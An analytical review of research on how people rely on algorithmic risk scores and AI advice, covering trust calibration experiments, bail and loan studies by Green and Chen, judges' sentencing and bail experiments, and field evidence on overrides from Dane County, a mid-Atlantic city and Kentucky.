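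This is a broadly sensible use of the evidence. A model that is right 90% of the time will get 16 or fewer out of 20 predictions right about 13% of the time, so an observed accuracy of 80% is only weak evidence against a claim of 90%. It will get 11 or fewer right less than 0.01% of the time, so an observed 55% is good reason to reject the claim. But the screen showed participants the model's accuracy as a number, so they did not have to detect it themselves. The experiments show that laypeople respond to an accuracy figure when they have one, but a judge or loan officer would need someone to compile it.

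Telling people how accurate a model is does not always lead them to use it well. He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023), in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, found that familiar analogies helped people understand an accuracy figure but did not necessarily help them rely on the AI appropriately or get better results. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants read that an AI had been right about 76% of the time. They got 37.0% of the questions right alone and 49.8% after seeing its answers. Copying its answers would have scored about 76% if the AI did as well on these questions as it had before. When participants also saw explanations, their accuracy was essentially unchanged, at 48.8%, but their confidence rose. The experiment was small, with about 27 participants, judging by its test statistics.

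### Judging a model without outcomes

When people aren't told how well a model performs, they tend to judge it by how often it agrees with them. In three experiments, Lu and Yin (2021, *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*) found that people's reliance on a model depended on its agreement with them in the cases where they felt most confident. This effect changed once participants learned the model's overall performance.

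How well this shortcut works depends on how often people are right when they feel sure. Suppose the questions are yes-or-no and the person and the model make errors independently. Someone who is right on 95% of the cases they feel sure about will agree with an 80% accurate model 77% of the time (0.95 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.20) and with a 60% accurate model 59% of the time, so the two models are easy to tell apart. Someone who is right on only 60% of those cases will agree with the models 56% and 52% of the time, which makes them very hard to tell apart. Agreement is therefore a poor guide for people like Green and Chen's bail participants, whose confidence did not track their performance.

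*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested much larger differences in accuracy, with and without outcomes. Psychology students answered 30 two-choice questions on science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a chatbot that argued for an answer the researchers had assigned. In the first four conversations, the chatbot was always right, right half the time or always wrong. In the fifth, it always argued against the student's own answer. The table shows how often students then adopted the chatbot's answer.

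| Chatbot's record on the first four questions | Students saw the correct answers | Students did not |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

The two columns come from separate experiments, with 123 and 128 students. Jones and colleagues then ran a third experiment, randomly assigning 420 students to see the correct answers or not, and again found that the chatbot's record mattered only for students who saw the answers. Among those who talked with the chatbot and saw no answers, 48% adopted its final answer if it had always been wrong and 38% if it had always been right, but the difference was not statistically significant.

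Four known outcomes were enough in these experiments because the researchers compared a chatbot that was always right with one that was always wrong. By the same standards as in the bail calculation, it would take more than 500 cases to notice a smaller difference, such as a drop in accuracy from 80% to 75%.

Students without feedback noticed some of the chatbot's errors, but this did not make them rely on it less by the last conversation. When the chatbot disagreed with them on the first question, before it had a track record, students in the first two experiments adopted its answer 84% of the time if it was right and 57% of the time if it was wrong. They had felt very sure of their own answer to that question. On the last question, where they had felt least sure, they followed true and false advice about equally often. Afterwards, students without feedback also rated the always-wrong chatbot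 as mistaken more often than the always-right one.

### From average accuracy to single errors

A reviewer who knows that a model is right 80% of the time still has to work out which answers are wrong. Some systems help by reporting a confidence level with each answer. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) tested whether people can learn what these levels mean when they are higher or lower than the AI's actual accuracy. In each of 50 rounds, 200 participants watched a one-second animation of coloured dots, then saw which colour an AI said had more dots and how confident it was. They judged whether the AI was right and immediately saw the answer. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so the reported confidence was the only useful clue to whether the AI was right.

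Between the first ten trials and the last ten, participants' accuracy rose from 62% to 86% when the AI reported its confidence in the ordinary way, from 55% to 87% when it was overconfident, and from 62% to 88% when it was underconfident. In a fourth group, high confidence meant that the AI was probably wrong. That group's accuracy rose from 42% to 69%, but 44% of its participants still scored 60% or lower in the last 20 trials.

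Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a simple model. If c is the AI's reported confidence and v is the chance of being right that the person gives it, then

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c)),

where b is the person's baseline trust and w is their sensitivity to the reported confidence. At the start, b averaged 0.60. When the AI reported 50% confidence, the last term was zero, and people gave it about a 65% chance of being right. After each answer, b changes by a learning rate times (g − v), where g is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. With a learning rate of 0.2, one error at 50% confidence lowers b to 0.47 and v to about 62%. A similar rule updates w. Both rules need g, so in this model a person who never sees an outcome never learns.

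The task was also far easier than judging a risk score. Someone who used the reported confidence perfectly could have told right answers from wrong ones 97% of the time. A bail score offers no sign nearly as reliable of which estimates are good, which may be one reason why seeing 40 outcomes did not help Green and Chen's feedback group.

Learning that a model is usually right can also make its remaining errors harder to catch. In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, the chatbot always argued for the wrong answer to the last question, which students had already answered correctly with an average confidence of 95%. Among students who had seen the correct answers to the earlier questions, 67% gave up their own correct answer if the chatbot had been right all four times, and 21% did if it had been wrong all four times. Relying more on the chatbot with the better record was reasonable,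 but it led most of those students into the error. Among other students, who saw only a one-line statement of the chatbot's answer, 25% gave up their correct answer after four right answers from the chatbot and 6% after four wrong ones. A one-line statement is closer to how a court or clinic sees a model's output.

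## How a risk score changes the weight given to risk

In their first two experiments, Green and Chen asked people only to estimate risk, but judges and loan officers must also decide how much risk to accept. That decision depends on values, such as how much a missed court date matters compared with a person's liberty, so data on past outcomes can't settle it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi likewise argue that the cut-off above which a tool labels someone high risk is a normative choice rather than an empirical one.

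*Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2021) divides decisions about risk, such as whether to release a defendant or approve a loan, into two steps. In the prediction step, a person estimates the risk from the facts. In the decision step, the person weighs that risk against everything else that matters and makes a choice. Green and Chen suspected that a risk score would affect the decision step as well as the prediction step, because drawing attention to one bad outcome would make people more eager to avoid it. Supporters of risk scores assume that a score changes only the prediction step, and that better estimates therefore lead directly to better decisions.

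### How a better estimate can lead to a refusal

The numbers in this example are invented. A government loan officer values the good that a home repair loan would do at 50 points and the harm of a default at 100 points. If p is the perceived risk of default, the officer refuses when

p × 100 > 50,

which means at any risk above 50%. An applicant has a true risk of 30%. Without a score, the officer guesses 40%, so the expected harm is 40 points and the officer approves the loan. With a score, the officer correctly puts the risk at 30%, but the score has also made a default seem twice as bad, at 200 points. The expected harm is now 0.3 × 200 = 60 points, and the officer refuses. The estimate is lower and more accurate than before, but the highest risk the officer will accept has fallen from 50% to 25%.

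To detect a change in the decision step, a researcher has to know the officer's estimate of the risk as well as the decision. Someone who saw only the two decisions might think that the score had raised that estimate.

### The experiment with bail and home improvement loans

Green and Chen ran the experiment in May 2020 with 2,140 Mechanical Turk workers, of whom 1,040 judged bail cases and 1,100 judged applications for government home improvement loans. The US government offers these loans to people on low incomes who can't get affordable loans from banks, so a programme that avoided all risk would defeat its purpose. Green and Chen knew of no government that used risk scores for these loans. They built their loan model from 45,218 Lending Club loans for home improvements.

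The researchers had separate groups estimate risk and make decisions, because asking for an estimate before each decision would have made everyone think about risk, including people who saw no score. In each setting, half of the participants saw the score. Within each half, about a quarter estimated the risk for 40 people, and the rest made yes-or-no decisions about 30 people from the same pool of 300. A tutorial explained the competing aims of the decision. The score was a percentage with no recommendation attached, so it offered less protection from blame than a recommendation can offer a judge.

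For each defendant or applicant, Green and Chen averaged about 18 estimates from people who saw the score and, separately, about 18 from people who did not. They used these averages as the perceived risk of the people who made decisions under the same conditions. Then they fitted the model

log(d / (1 − d)) = a + b × r + s × (c + e × r),

where d is the probability of detention or refusal, r is the perceived risk in units of ten percentage points, and s is 1 if participants saw the score and 0 if they did not. The full model also allowed for differences between participants and between cases. If a score changes only the prediction step, c and e should both be zero, because the same perceived risk should lead to the same decision with or without the score.

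That assumption did not hold in either setting. For bail, c was −1.14 and e was 0.27. For loans, c was 0.74 and e was close to zero. The table shows what the fitted model implies.

| Perceived risk | Detention, no score | Detention, with score | Loan refusal, no score | Loan refusal, with score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.6% | 4.7% | 2.8% | 6.0% |
| 30% | 28.1% | 21.8% | 8.7% | 18.8% |
| 50% | 56.4% | 61.1% | 23.9% | 45.8% |
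| 70% | 81.0% | 89.8% | 50.8% | 75.3% |

The score did improve predictions. The average Brier reward rose from 0.72 to 0.75 for bail and from 0.75 to 0.83 for loans.

In the bail setting, people who saw the score responded more sharply to differences in risk. Each ten-point rise in perceived risk multiplied the odds of detention by 2.39 with the score and by 1.82 without it. The score made detention less likely when perceived risk was below about 42%, and more likely when it was above. This pattern favoured white defendants, whose average perceived risk with the score was 35.7%, compared with 40.7% for black defendants.

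In the loan setting, the score lowered the average perceived risk from 38.5% to 24.3%, much closer to the 15.3% of borrowers in the pool who defaulted. Refusals did not fall with it. They went from 22.1% to 23.1%, a change that was not statistically significant. According to the fitted model, a typical participant without a score would refuse a typical applicant with a perceived risk of 38.5% about 14% of the time. Lowering the perceived risk to 24.3% would cut that to about 6% if nothing else changed. With the score shown, the participant would still refuse about 14% of the time at the lower perceived risk.

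### What the 1.9% and 8.3% measure

Green and Chen summarize the harm as a 1.9% increase in the racial disparity in detention and an 8.3% reduction in government aid, both in percentage points. They got these figures by simulating how the participants would have decided the cases of more than 4,000 other defendants and a similar number of loan applicants. They compared the results with a hypothetical world in which the score improves people's estimates of risk without changing how they turn those estimates into decisions.

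Changing the decision step widened the gap between black and white defendants' detention rates by about a third, from 5.6 percentage points in the hypothetical world to 7.5. The change also lowered detention by 3.0 points for black defendants and 4.9 points for white defendants, and it cut the false positive rate from 27.4% to 24.2%. Better estimates alone would have changed none of these figures, so all of the simulated benefit of the bail score came from the change that widened the gap.

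The change in the gap between black and white defendants in participants' actual decisions is less clear. In Green and Chen's overall figures, the gap grew from 8.8 to 10.4 points. But their averages across defendants show detention falling by 2.2 points for black defendants and 2.8 for white defendants, which would widen the gap by only 0.6 points.

The simulated refusal rate for loans was 22.2% without a risk score and 23.2% with one. If the score had improved risk estimates without changing the weight people gave to risk, the rate would have been 14.9%. The change in weight therefore added 8.3 points, more than offsetting the 7.3-point drop that better estimates alone would have produced.

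### Whether the decision step really changed

The bail result could arise even if nobody's view of acceptable risk changed. Green and Chen used the average estimate for each defendant, but participants decided using their own estimates, which had a standard deviation of about 22 points. A score probably brings people's estimates closer together, since two in five answers in the 2018 experiment matched it exactly. Suppose everyone detains any defendant whose risk they put above 50%, and the average estimate for one defendant is 60%. If individual estimates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 points, about 69% of participants will detain this defendant. If the standard deviation is 10 points, about 84% will. For a defendant with an average estimate of 40%, the figures are 31% and 16%. Participants would therefore seem more sensitive to risk only because their estimates had moved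 closer together.

Closer agreement can't explain the loan result, because it should have reduced refusals for low-risk applicants, and the model shows an increase. But the people who made loan decisions may have given the score less attention than the people who estimated risk, who could earn up to a dollar extra for accuracy. If so, the risk they perceived stayed higher than Green and Chen assumed. Green and Chen reject this explanation because almost half of the applicants whose estimated risk fell were more likely to be refused when participants saw the score. They think it implausible that a score would lower one group of participants' risk estimates and raise the other's. But if the decision-makers had ignored the score completely, chance alone would have produced more refusals for about half of the applicants.

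Refusals tended to fall more for applicants whose estimated risk fell more, so the decision-makers did not completely ignore the lower estimates. They may also have compared applicants with one another and refused the riskiest few, in which case lowering everyone's score would have made little difference. The experiment gives good evidence that lower estimates of risk do not always lead to more loans, and weaker evidence that greater aversion to risk is the reason.

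Participants reported no such aversion. Those who had seen a score expressed less support for basing decisions on risk than those who had not. When Green and Chen asked participants to divide 100 points among the aims of a loan decision, those who had seen the score gave 39 to the applicant's likelihood of paying, and those who had not gave 41. Either the score changed their decisions without their noticing, or it changed the decision step less than the model implies. If they did not notice, a judge describing what a score contributed, as in *Loomis*, could miss the effect too.

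These participants were laypeople, and those who made decisions received the same $3 whatever they decided. Green and Chen cite research in which the framing of a choice influenced judges, and reminders of risk influenced financial professionals more than laypeople. This makes a similar effect in professionals plausible, but confirming it would require testing them with a risk score.

### Sentencing experiments with law students and judges

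In *Evidence-Based Sentencing and the Scientific Rationalization of Discrimination*, Starr (2014) asked 83 law students to sentence two fictional men for stealing $100,000 worth of jewellery. Robert, a married executive, had stolen from his employer's stores over a long period and replaced the jewels with fakes. William, an unemployed 21-year-old high school dropout, had grabbed the jewellery from an open display case on impulse. Robert's crime was arguably worse, but William was more likely to reoffend. All the students read the same facts, and about half also read a score that rated Robert low risk and William moderate to high.

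Of the 43 students without the score, 17 gave Robert the longer sentence and 13 gave it to William. Of the 40 with the score, 8 gave Robert the longer sentence and 23 gave it to William. The others in each group gave equal sentences. The score lengthened William's sentence relative to Robert's by about 20 months, and the average sentence was five years. Starr suggests that the score led some students to give more weight to the risk of reoffending. But Starr did not ask the students to estimate that risk, and as Green and Chen note, the score may simply have changed their estimates.

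*Impact of risk assessment on judges' fairness in sentencing relatively poor defendants* (Skeem, Scurich and Monahan, 2020) reports a similar test with 340 judges. Each judge read one of four versions of a drug case and chose probation, jail or prison. The defendant was either a casual labourer who had left high school early or a computer technician with a degree, and the file either did or did not include risk information. That information was the same for both men. Palo Alto University's *The role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms in criminal justice* quotes the resulting probabilities of jail or prison.

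| Defendant | Without risk information | With risk information |
|---|---|---|
| Relatively poor | 45.8% | 61.2% |
| Relatively affluent | 59.5% | 44.4% |

The two changes almost cancel out, so a court system that tracked only its overall incarceration rate would have seen no effect. Skeem and colleagues think that poverty can make an offender seem less to blame for a past crime but more likely to commit a future one. Risk information may have shifted judges' attention from blame to risk. It may also have led them to read the same score as a higher risk when the defendant was poor, which would be a change in how they predict risk. The experiment can't separate these two explanations.

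Skeem and colleagues did not expect the reversal, which is a reason to replicate the study. They also chose a borderline case, where a judge has the most freedom, and warn that the effect is probably weaker in a real courtroom.

Another experiment with judges found a smaller effect. Jonnson and Viljoen (2020), in *What are Judges' Views of Risk Assessments*, gave 139 judges a file on an adolescent who had admitted a theft. When the file described a high-risk youth, 56.0% of judges who saw a formal risk rating recommended custody or a residential placement, compared with 48.8% of those who did not, a negligible difference in a sample this small. The rating had more effect on the choice of programme. With the rating, 96.0% of judges recommended intensive treatment or support, compared with 78.6% without it. But the test of whether the rating's effect depended on the youth's risk fell just short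 of significance (p = 0.062). The rating did not make judges more pessimistic about the youth's character or chances of reform. Jonnson and Viljoen suggest that judges could already tell the level of risk from the facts in the file.

### Whether more attention to risk is a fault

A legislature might want judges to pay more attention to risk. Jennifer Skeem, who led the study of 340 judges, has argued for using risk within limits set by how blameworthy the offender is. In an example reported by Vanderbilt University (2014), if the morally appropriate sentence for a crime is between five and nine years, a judge could give a low-risk offender five years and a high-risk offender nine. In Jonnson and Viljoen's study, the extra attention to risk led mainly to more intensive programmes, which many people would welcome.

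Green and Chen object that a score can change how much weight people give to risk without anyone having chosen that change. Skeem's proposal, by contrast, is explicit about how much a defendant's risk may add to a sentence. In the loan experiment, nobody told participants to become stricter, and their greater strictness worked against a programme meant for applicants whom banks consider too risky. It is harder to say whether the shift in the bail experiment was a fault, because the shift reduced detention overall but gave black defendants a smaller share of the benefit.

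Even a judge who cared only about preventing crime would have reason not to rely too heavily on a risk score. A score estimates how likely someone is to reoffend, but a judge choosing between three and five years in prison needs to know how much crime the two extra years would prevent. Starr cites a study in which longer sentences deterred older offenders much more than younger ones, although risk tools rate younger people as higher risk. In *Triage Score*, Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) propose scores that account for what would happen under each possible decision and how much the decision-maker values each outcome. When they applied these scores to data from their own randomized trial of a pretrial risk score, they reached substantially different conclusions about which policies worked best.

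## What judges do with risk scores in court

Most participants in the experiments so far were laypeople, and the judges among them ruled on hypothetical cases. A judge in a real court hears the lawyers, has to answer for the decision and in many places must win elections. Court records therefore give more realistic evidence of how judges use scores, but it is harder to tell from them whether a decision was right.

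### The selective labels problem

The selective labels problem, which limited Green and Chen's experiments, also affects studies of real judges. Court records never show what a jailed defendant would have done if released, so researchers have outcomes, or "labels", only for the defendants that judges released.

The problem is especially serious for overrides. When a judge jails a defendant whom the score rated as low risk, the judge may have noticed a danger that the model missed or may have discarded a good prediction, and the records look the same either way. Researchers can't simply use the outcomes of released defendants with the same score to estimate what the jailed defendant would have done, because the judge may have had a good reason to treat that defendant differently.

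### How randomizing the score helps

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) showed how to measure whether a score reduces errors without knowing what any jailed person would have done if released. Their method works in trials that randomize, case by case, whether the judge sees the score. It counts an error when the judge releases someone without cash bail who then commits a new crime (a missed offence), or demands cash bail from someone who would have committed no crime without it (unnecessary cash bail).

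The numbers in this example are invented. In 1,000 cases where the judge sees no score, 750 people go free without cash bail, of whom 200 offend and 550 do not. In another 1,000 cases where the judge sees the score, 760 people go free without cash bail, of whom 195 offend and 565 do not. So 5 fewer released people offend when the judge sees the score.

Nobody can count the unnecessary cash bails in either group. But because chance formed the groups, both contain about the same number of people who would not offend. Call that number N. Without the score, N − 550 of them faced unnecessary cash bail, and with the score N − 565 did. The difference is 15, whatever N is, so the score prevented 20 errors per 1,000 cases in total. In general,

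F₁ − F₀ = −(T₁ − T₀),

where F is the share of cases with unnecessary cash bail, T is the share in which the judge released someone who did not offend, and 1 and 0 stand for the groups with and without the score.

The method assumes that the score affects the defendant only through the judge's decision. It also assumes that seeing a score in one case does not change what the judge does in later cases. The second assumption is less certain, because people who saw many scores in Noti and Chen's experiment learned to make estimates that resembled them. If a judge learns the same way, decisions without the score will improve too, and the trial will understate the score's benefit. Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed only each person's first arrest to reduce this risk, and they cite earlier evidence from the same trial that suggests scores had little effect on later cases.

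The method also defines a correct decision narrowly. It counts cash bail as correct if the person would have offended without it, even if they pay it and offend anyway.

### The trial in Dane County

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to their own trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. At the first hearing after an arrest, a judge there chooses between cash bail and a "signature bond", which requires no deposit. This choice does not fully determine who stays in jail, because some people pay their bail and some people with a signature bond are kept in jail at the request of another authority, such as an immigration agency.

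The judge's aid was the Public Safety Assessment, or PSA, which uses age and criminal history but not race or gender. It rates the risk that a defendant will miss court and the risk of a new crime on six-level scales, and flags a risk of violent crime. A fixed formula turns these ratings into a recommendation of cash bail or a signature bond. The same judge decided cases with and without the PSA. The analysis covers 1,891 cases, about 40% of those in the trial, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present it as an illustration of their method, not as the trial's final result.

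The judge departed from the PSA's recommendation in slightly more than 30% of cases, usually to be more lenient. Seeing the recommendation raised the judge's agreement with it by 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0, but did not change missed offences, unnecessary cash bail or the total error rate by a statistically significant amount. The results were similar when Ben-Michael and colleagues separately analysed cases where the PSA recommended cash bail and cases where it recommended a signature bond.

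The trial could easily have missed a real benefit. If the PSA changed only about 5.6% of decisions, the error rate could have fallen by at most 5.6 points, even if every change corrected an error. If the judge gave three-quarters of arrestees a signature bond and a quarter of those people offended, the margin of error for the change in the error rate would be about seven points either way with 1,891 cases. Ben-Michael and colleagues adjusted for the characteristics of each case, which would narrow that margin somewhat, and they call their estimates relatively precise. Even so, the result is better evidence against a large improvement than against a small one.

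### How the algorithm would have done alone

The PSA never decided a case by itself, but the trial gives a range for how well it would have done. When the PSA recommended cash bail and the judge gave a signature bond, researchers can judge the recommendation by what the person did after release. When the judge demanded cash bail despite a recommendation for a signature bond, nobody knows what the person would have done on a signature bond, so the range has to cover every possibility.

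Suppose the two disagree in 300 of 1,000 cases. In 200 of these, the PSA recommends cash bail and the judge gives a signature bond, after which 60 people offend and 140 do not. In the other 100, the PSA recommends a signature bond and the judge demands cash bail. If h of those 100 people would not have offended, following the PSA every time would have these effects:

- Unnecessary cash bail would change by 140 − h, which is an increase of between 40 and 140 cases.
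- Missed offences would change by 40 − h, which is anything from 60 fewer to 40 more.
- Total errors would change by 180 − 2h, which is anything from 20 fewer to 180 more.

In this example, the PSA is certainly harsher than the judge, but it might make fewer errors overall. Ben-Michael and colleagues found much the same in the real data. The PSA alone would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the judge's decisions, while the difference in missed offences was generally not significant. Its total error rate was clearly higher than the judge's only for non-white arrestees.

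Which of the two does better therefore depends on how bad unnecessary cash bail is relative to a missed offence. In the example, the judge is sure to do better if one unnecessary cash bail counts as more than 1.5 missed offences. In the trial, the evidence favoured the judge when one unnecessary cash bail counted as at least 1.78 missed offences. Ben-Michael and colleagues tried values from 0.01 to 100 and found none at which the evidence favoured the PSA.

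The researchers also tested Llama 3, an open-source language model, by giving it the PSA's inputs and asking for a decision. Its decisions were also harsher than the judge's. Current language models are far more capable, but with the same inputs they would still have no information about what happened at the hearing.

Ben-Michael and colleagues estimated when the judge should see the PSA's recommendation. The best rule they found was to show it only when the scores for missing court and for new crime were both relatively high and the violence flag was set. This rule would have lowered the error rate by only about one percentage point compared with never showing the recommendation.

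### Judges who override the algorithm

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) studied bail decisions in a large mid-Atlantic city in the United States, where judges had long used a risk assessment. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The other 10% did better, and their overrides were fairer as well as more accurate.

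Their 2023 working paper explains the comparison in detail. The city's tool rated the risk of missing court and the risk of a new arrest from 1 to 6, and recommended release in about 84% of cases, usually with regular check-ins. The law there lets bail judges consider only facts that bear on those two risks. The paper uses "misconduct" to mean either missing court or being arrested again.

A judge may override the tool simply because the judge is stricter or more lenient than the people who chose its cut-off. To separate this from skill at prediction, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 16 of the 80 commit misconduct. If the algorithm had released the 80 defendants with the lowest scores, and 14 of them had committed misconduct, the cost of the judge's discretion would be

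16/80 − 14/80 = 20% − 17.5% = 2.5 percentage points.

The 14% figure is hard to measure because the algorithm would have released some people whom the judge jailed. Angelova and colleagues estimated such figures by comparing judges, since the city assigns cases to them roughly at random. Suppose that, among defendants below a certain score, judges who release 80% have a misconduct rate of 12% among the people they release, and judges who release 90% have a rate of 13%. If the trend continues, the rate would be 14% for a judge who released the whole group.

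This estimate depends on the trend continuing beyond the most lenient judge. Angelova and colleagues got similar results when they drew the trend in other ways, and when they extended it only as far as the most lenient judge and allowed for a range of outcomes among the remaining defendants. Without the random assignment, they could only have said that between 0% and 98% of judges did worse than the algorithm, depending on what the jailed defendants would have done if released.

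On average, judges' overrides raised defendants' misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or 15% of its average level. Nearly 70% of judges would have seen less misconduct if they had overridden the algorithm at random. Participants in Green and Chen's bail experiments also made their estimates less accurate when they departed from the score, but they lacked the extra information that the city's judges had.

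### What set the better judges apart

The judges who beat the algorithm were much less likely than the others to have worked in law enforcement. They were not noticeably more lenient or experienced, and their demographics and political affiliations were similar. They overrode the algorithm about as often as the other judges did, at similar scores and for defendants with similar records.

The difference seems to come from how judges used information that the algorithm did not have. To test this, Angelova and colleagues built a second algorithm that predicted judges' release decisions from the facts the original tool used. The better judges outperformed this imitation of themselves, which suggests that what else they noticed was useful. Whatever else the weaker judges considered made their decisions less accurate, since they did worse than their imitations.

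The weaker judges gave too much weight to facts that predict little, such as an out-of-state address, and too little to pretrial officers' warnings about aggravating factors. They also set money bail more often, while the better judges more often required counselling or addiction treatment. After a different defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial, the weaker judges became much more likely to jail low-risk defendants, but this did not detectably change the misconduct rate among the people they released.

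Angelova and colleagues also asked the judges what they consider when setting money bail. Weaker judges gave far more importance to demographic factors such as race, while better judges gave more to mental health, substance abuse and whether the defendant could afford to pay. These are correlations, so they don't prove that a weaker judge would improve by adopting the better judges' priorities.

In the December 2022 draft of the study, the weaker judges widened the gap in release rates between white and non-white defendants who were equally likely to commit misconduct, compared with the algorithm, while the better judges generally narrowed it. This is evidence against the objection that the weaker judges may have given up some accuracy to treat racial groups more equally.

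### Why the two studies disagree

The judge in Dane County did at least as well as the PSA at avoiding unnecessary cash bail, whereas most judges in the mid-Atlantic city did worse than their tool. This may be partly because the Dane County results come from one judge. If judges there vary as much as in the other city, that judge could be one of the few who outperform the algorithm. The two places also used different tools.

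The studies also examined different decisions and outcomes. Ben-Michael and colleagues studied cash bail decisions and, in their main results, measured new crimes. Angelova and colleagues studied release from jail and counted both missed court dates and new arrests, although their results were similar when they analyzed each kind of misconduct separately.

The choice of cut-off may matter most when comparing an algorithm with judges. Ben-Michael and colleagues used the PSA's recommendations unchanged, which called for cash bail more often than the judge did. Angelova and colleagues adjusted the algorithm's cut-off to match each judge's release rate. The same algorithm can do worse than judges under the first method but better under the second.

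| Who decides | Cash bail | Unnecessary cash bail | Missed offences | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 20 | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| Algorithm at its own cut-off | 50 | 35 | 5 | 40 |
| Algorithm at the judge's rate | 20 | 10 | 10 | 20 |

If the PSA is better than the judge at picking out the riskiest people, but the people who set its cut-off made it too strict, Dane County could benefit from keeping the scores and changing the formula that turns them into recommendations. The published results do not show whether this is the case, because Ben-Michael and colleagues did not compare the PSA with the judge at the same rate of cash bail.

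The mid-Atlantic study also has no data on unaided decisions, because the judges always had the algorithm's recommendation. It shows that most judges would have done better by following the algorithm's ranking, but not whether they would have done worse without its recommendations.

### Recommendations and blame in Kentucky

Judges may follow a recommendation for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, points out that the public can see a judge's mistake only when the judge was lenient and something went wrong. This gives judges an incentive to be strict. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied whether a recommendation to be lenient can offset that incentive.

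In Kentucky, pretrial officers scored each defendant from 0 to 24 with a 12-question checklist. Judges made bail decisions by phone, usually in a few minutes, and the officer could tell them whether the risk was low, moderate or high. In June 2011, a new law kept the scoring the same but recommended no money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk, about 90% of cases. A judge could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

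Before the law took effect, judges set no money bail in 31% of low- and moderate-risk cases. Afterwards the figure rose by about 15 percentage points. Decisions about high-risk defendants, for whom the law made no recommendation, hardly changed.

The recommendation may not explain all of this rise, because the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which they could previously ignore. Albright therefore compared defendants just below and just above the cut-off for high risk. Those just below it were 6.5 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail before the law and 12.7 points more likely after it. The increase of 6.2 points should mostly reflect the recommendation, since the risk levels on either side of the cut-off had not changed.

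Albright estimated that judges had already been using the risk level in about 80% of cases. After accounting for the other 20%, the recommendation itself raised the share of defendants who avoided money bail by 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points. This is an increase of roughly 30% to 40%, because only 16% of defendants just above the cut-off avoided money bail.

As another check, Albright looked at people charged with misdemeanours who had a score of zero. Judges hardly need a label to see that they are low risk, but the share who avoided money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

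Albright's explanation is that the recommendation shifted some of the blame for a bad outcome from the judge to the legislature. In Albright's model, a judge sets money bail when

p × B > d × C,

where p is the chance that the defendant commits misconduct if released without money bail, B is the blame the judge would then face, d is the chance that money bail keeps the defendant in jail, and C is the cost to the judge of jailing someone. Suppose p is 20%, B is 100, d is 50% and C is 30. The left side is 20 and the right side is 15, so the judge sets money bail. If the recommendation reduces B to 60, the left side falls to 12 and the judge does not. The judge's estimate of the risk is the same in both cases. Green and Chen's loan participants seemed to give risk more weight after seeing a score, whereas Kentucky's judges seem to have given it less after receiving a recommendation.

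Nobody measured blame directly, and judges may instead have wanted to respect the legislature's wishes, or found it easier to agree than to give a reason for disagreeing. Evidence from elections makes blame a more plausible explanation. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before a competitive partisan election. Their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards, and misconduct rates changed little. The recommendations do not become more accurate before an election, so these judges were probably responding to public scrutiny.

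### Race and the Kentucky recommendation

The March 2024 draft of Albright's paper also reports effects by race, which the April 2025 draft leaves out. Among low- and moderate-risk defendants, the recommendation raised the share who avoided money bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for black defendants. Before the law, these white and black defendants had received similar treatment. Afterwards, the white defendants were about 10 points more likely to avoid money bail.

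Judges who saw more black defendants tended to follow the recommendation less. If the black share of a judge's caseload was 10 percentage points higher, the judge's response to the recommendation was 4.1 points smaller on average. When Albright allowed each judge to respond differently to the law, the racial difference in the recommendation's effect shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant. The disparate interactions in Green and Chen's experiments arose among people who judged both black and white defendants, but in Albright's study most of the gap came from differences between judges, who usually work in the same county for years. A statewide gap can therefore widen even if every judge treats black and white defendants alike.

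The draft does not establish why these judges responded less. Albright suggests that a recommendation may give judges less political cover in more racially mixed places.

If judges had always followed the recommendation, black defendants would still have been 3.3 percentage points less likely than white defendants to avoid money bail, because they had higher risk scores on average. Judges' overrides widened the gap to 9.3 points, nearly three times as large.

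### Sentencing in Virginia

Overrides are harder to assess at sentencing because judges have aims besides preventing crime. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied how judges in Virginia used risk assessments at sentencing. Albright cites their work as evidence that judges may be more lenient towards white defendants than black defendants with the same score, and that judges' responses to an algorithm may depend on the defendant's age.

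A judge who gives a young offender a shorter sentence despite a high risk score is not necessarily mistaken about the risk. The judge may accept the score as accurate but think the offender is less to blame because of age. Angelova and colleagues avoided this problem by studying bail in a place where the law allows judges only one aim. If they had applied the same test to sentencing, they would have counted some deliberate acts of mercy as bad predictions.

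### Over-reliance and under-reliance in court

Most judges in the mid-Atlantic city relied too little on the algorithm, rejecting advice that was better than their own judgement. In Dane County, more people would have faced unnecessary cash bail if the judge had followed every PSA recommendation. Telling judges to follow the algorithm more often could therefore improve decisions in one court and make them harsher in another.

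A court can't tell from the number of overrides whether its judges are improving on the algorithm or doing worse. In the mid-Atlantic city, judges who did better than the algorithm and judges who did worse overrode it at similar rates, so limiting all judges to the same number of overrides would restrict both groups equally. For the same reason, the 10% disagreement rate that the Supreme Court of Wisconsin cited in *Loomis* is little help in judging whether the disagreements are good ones.

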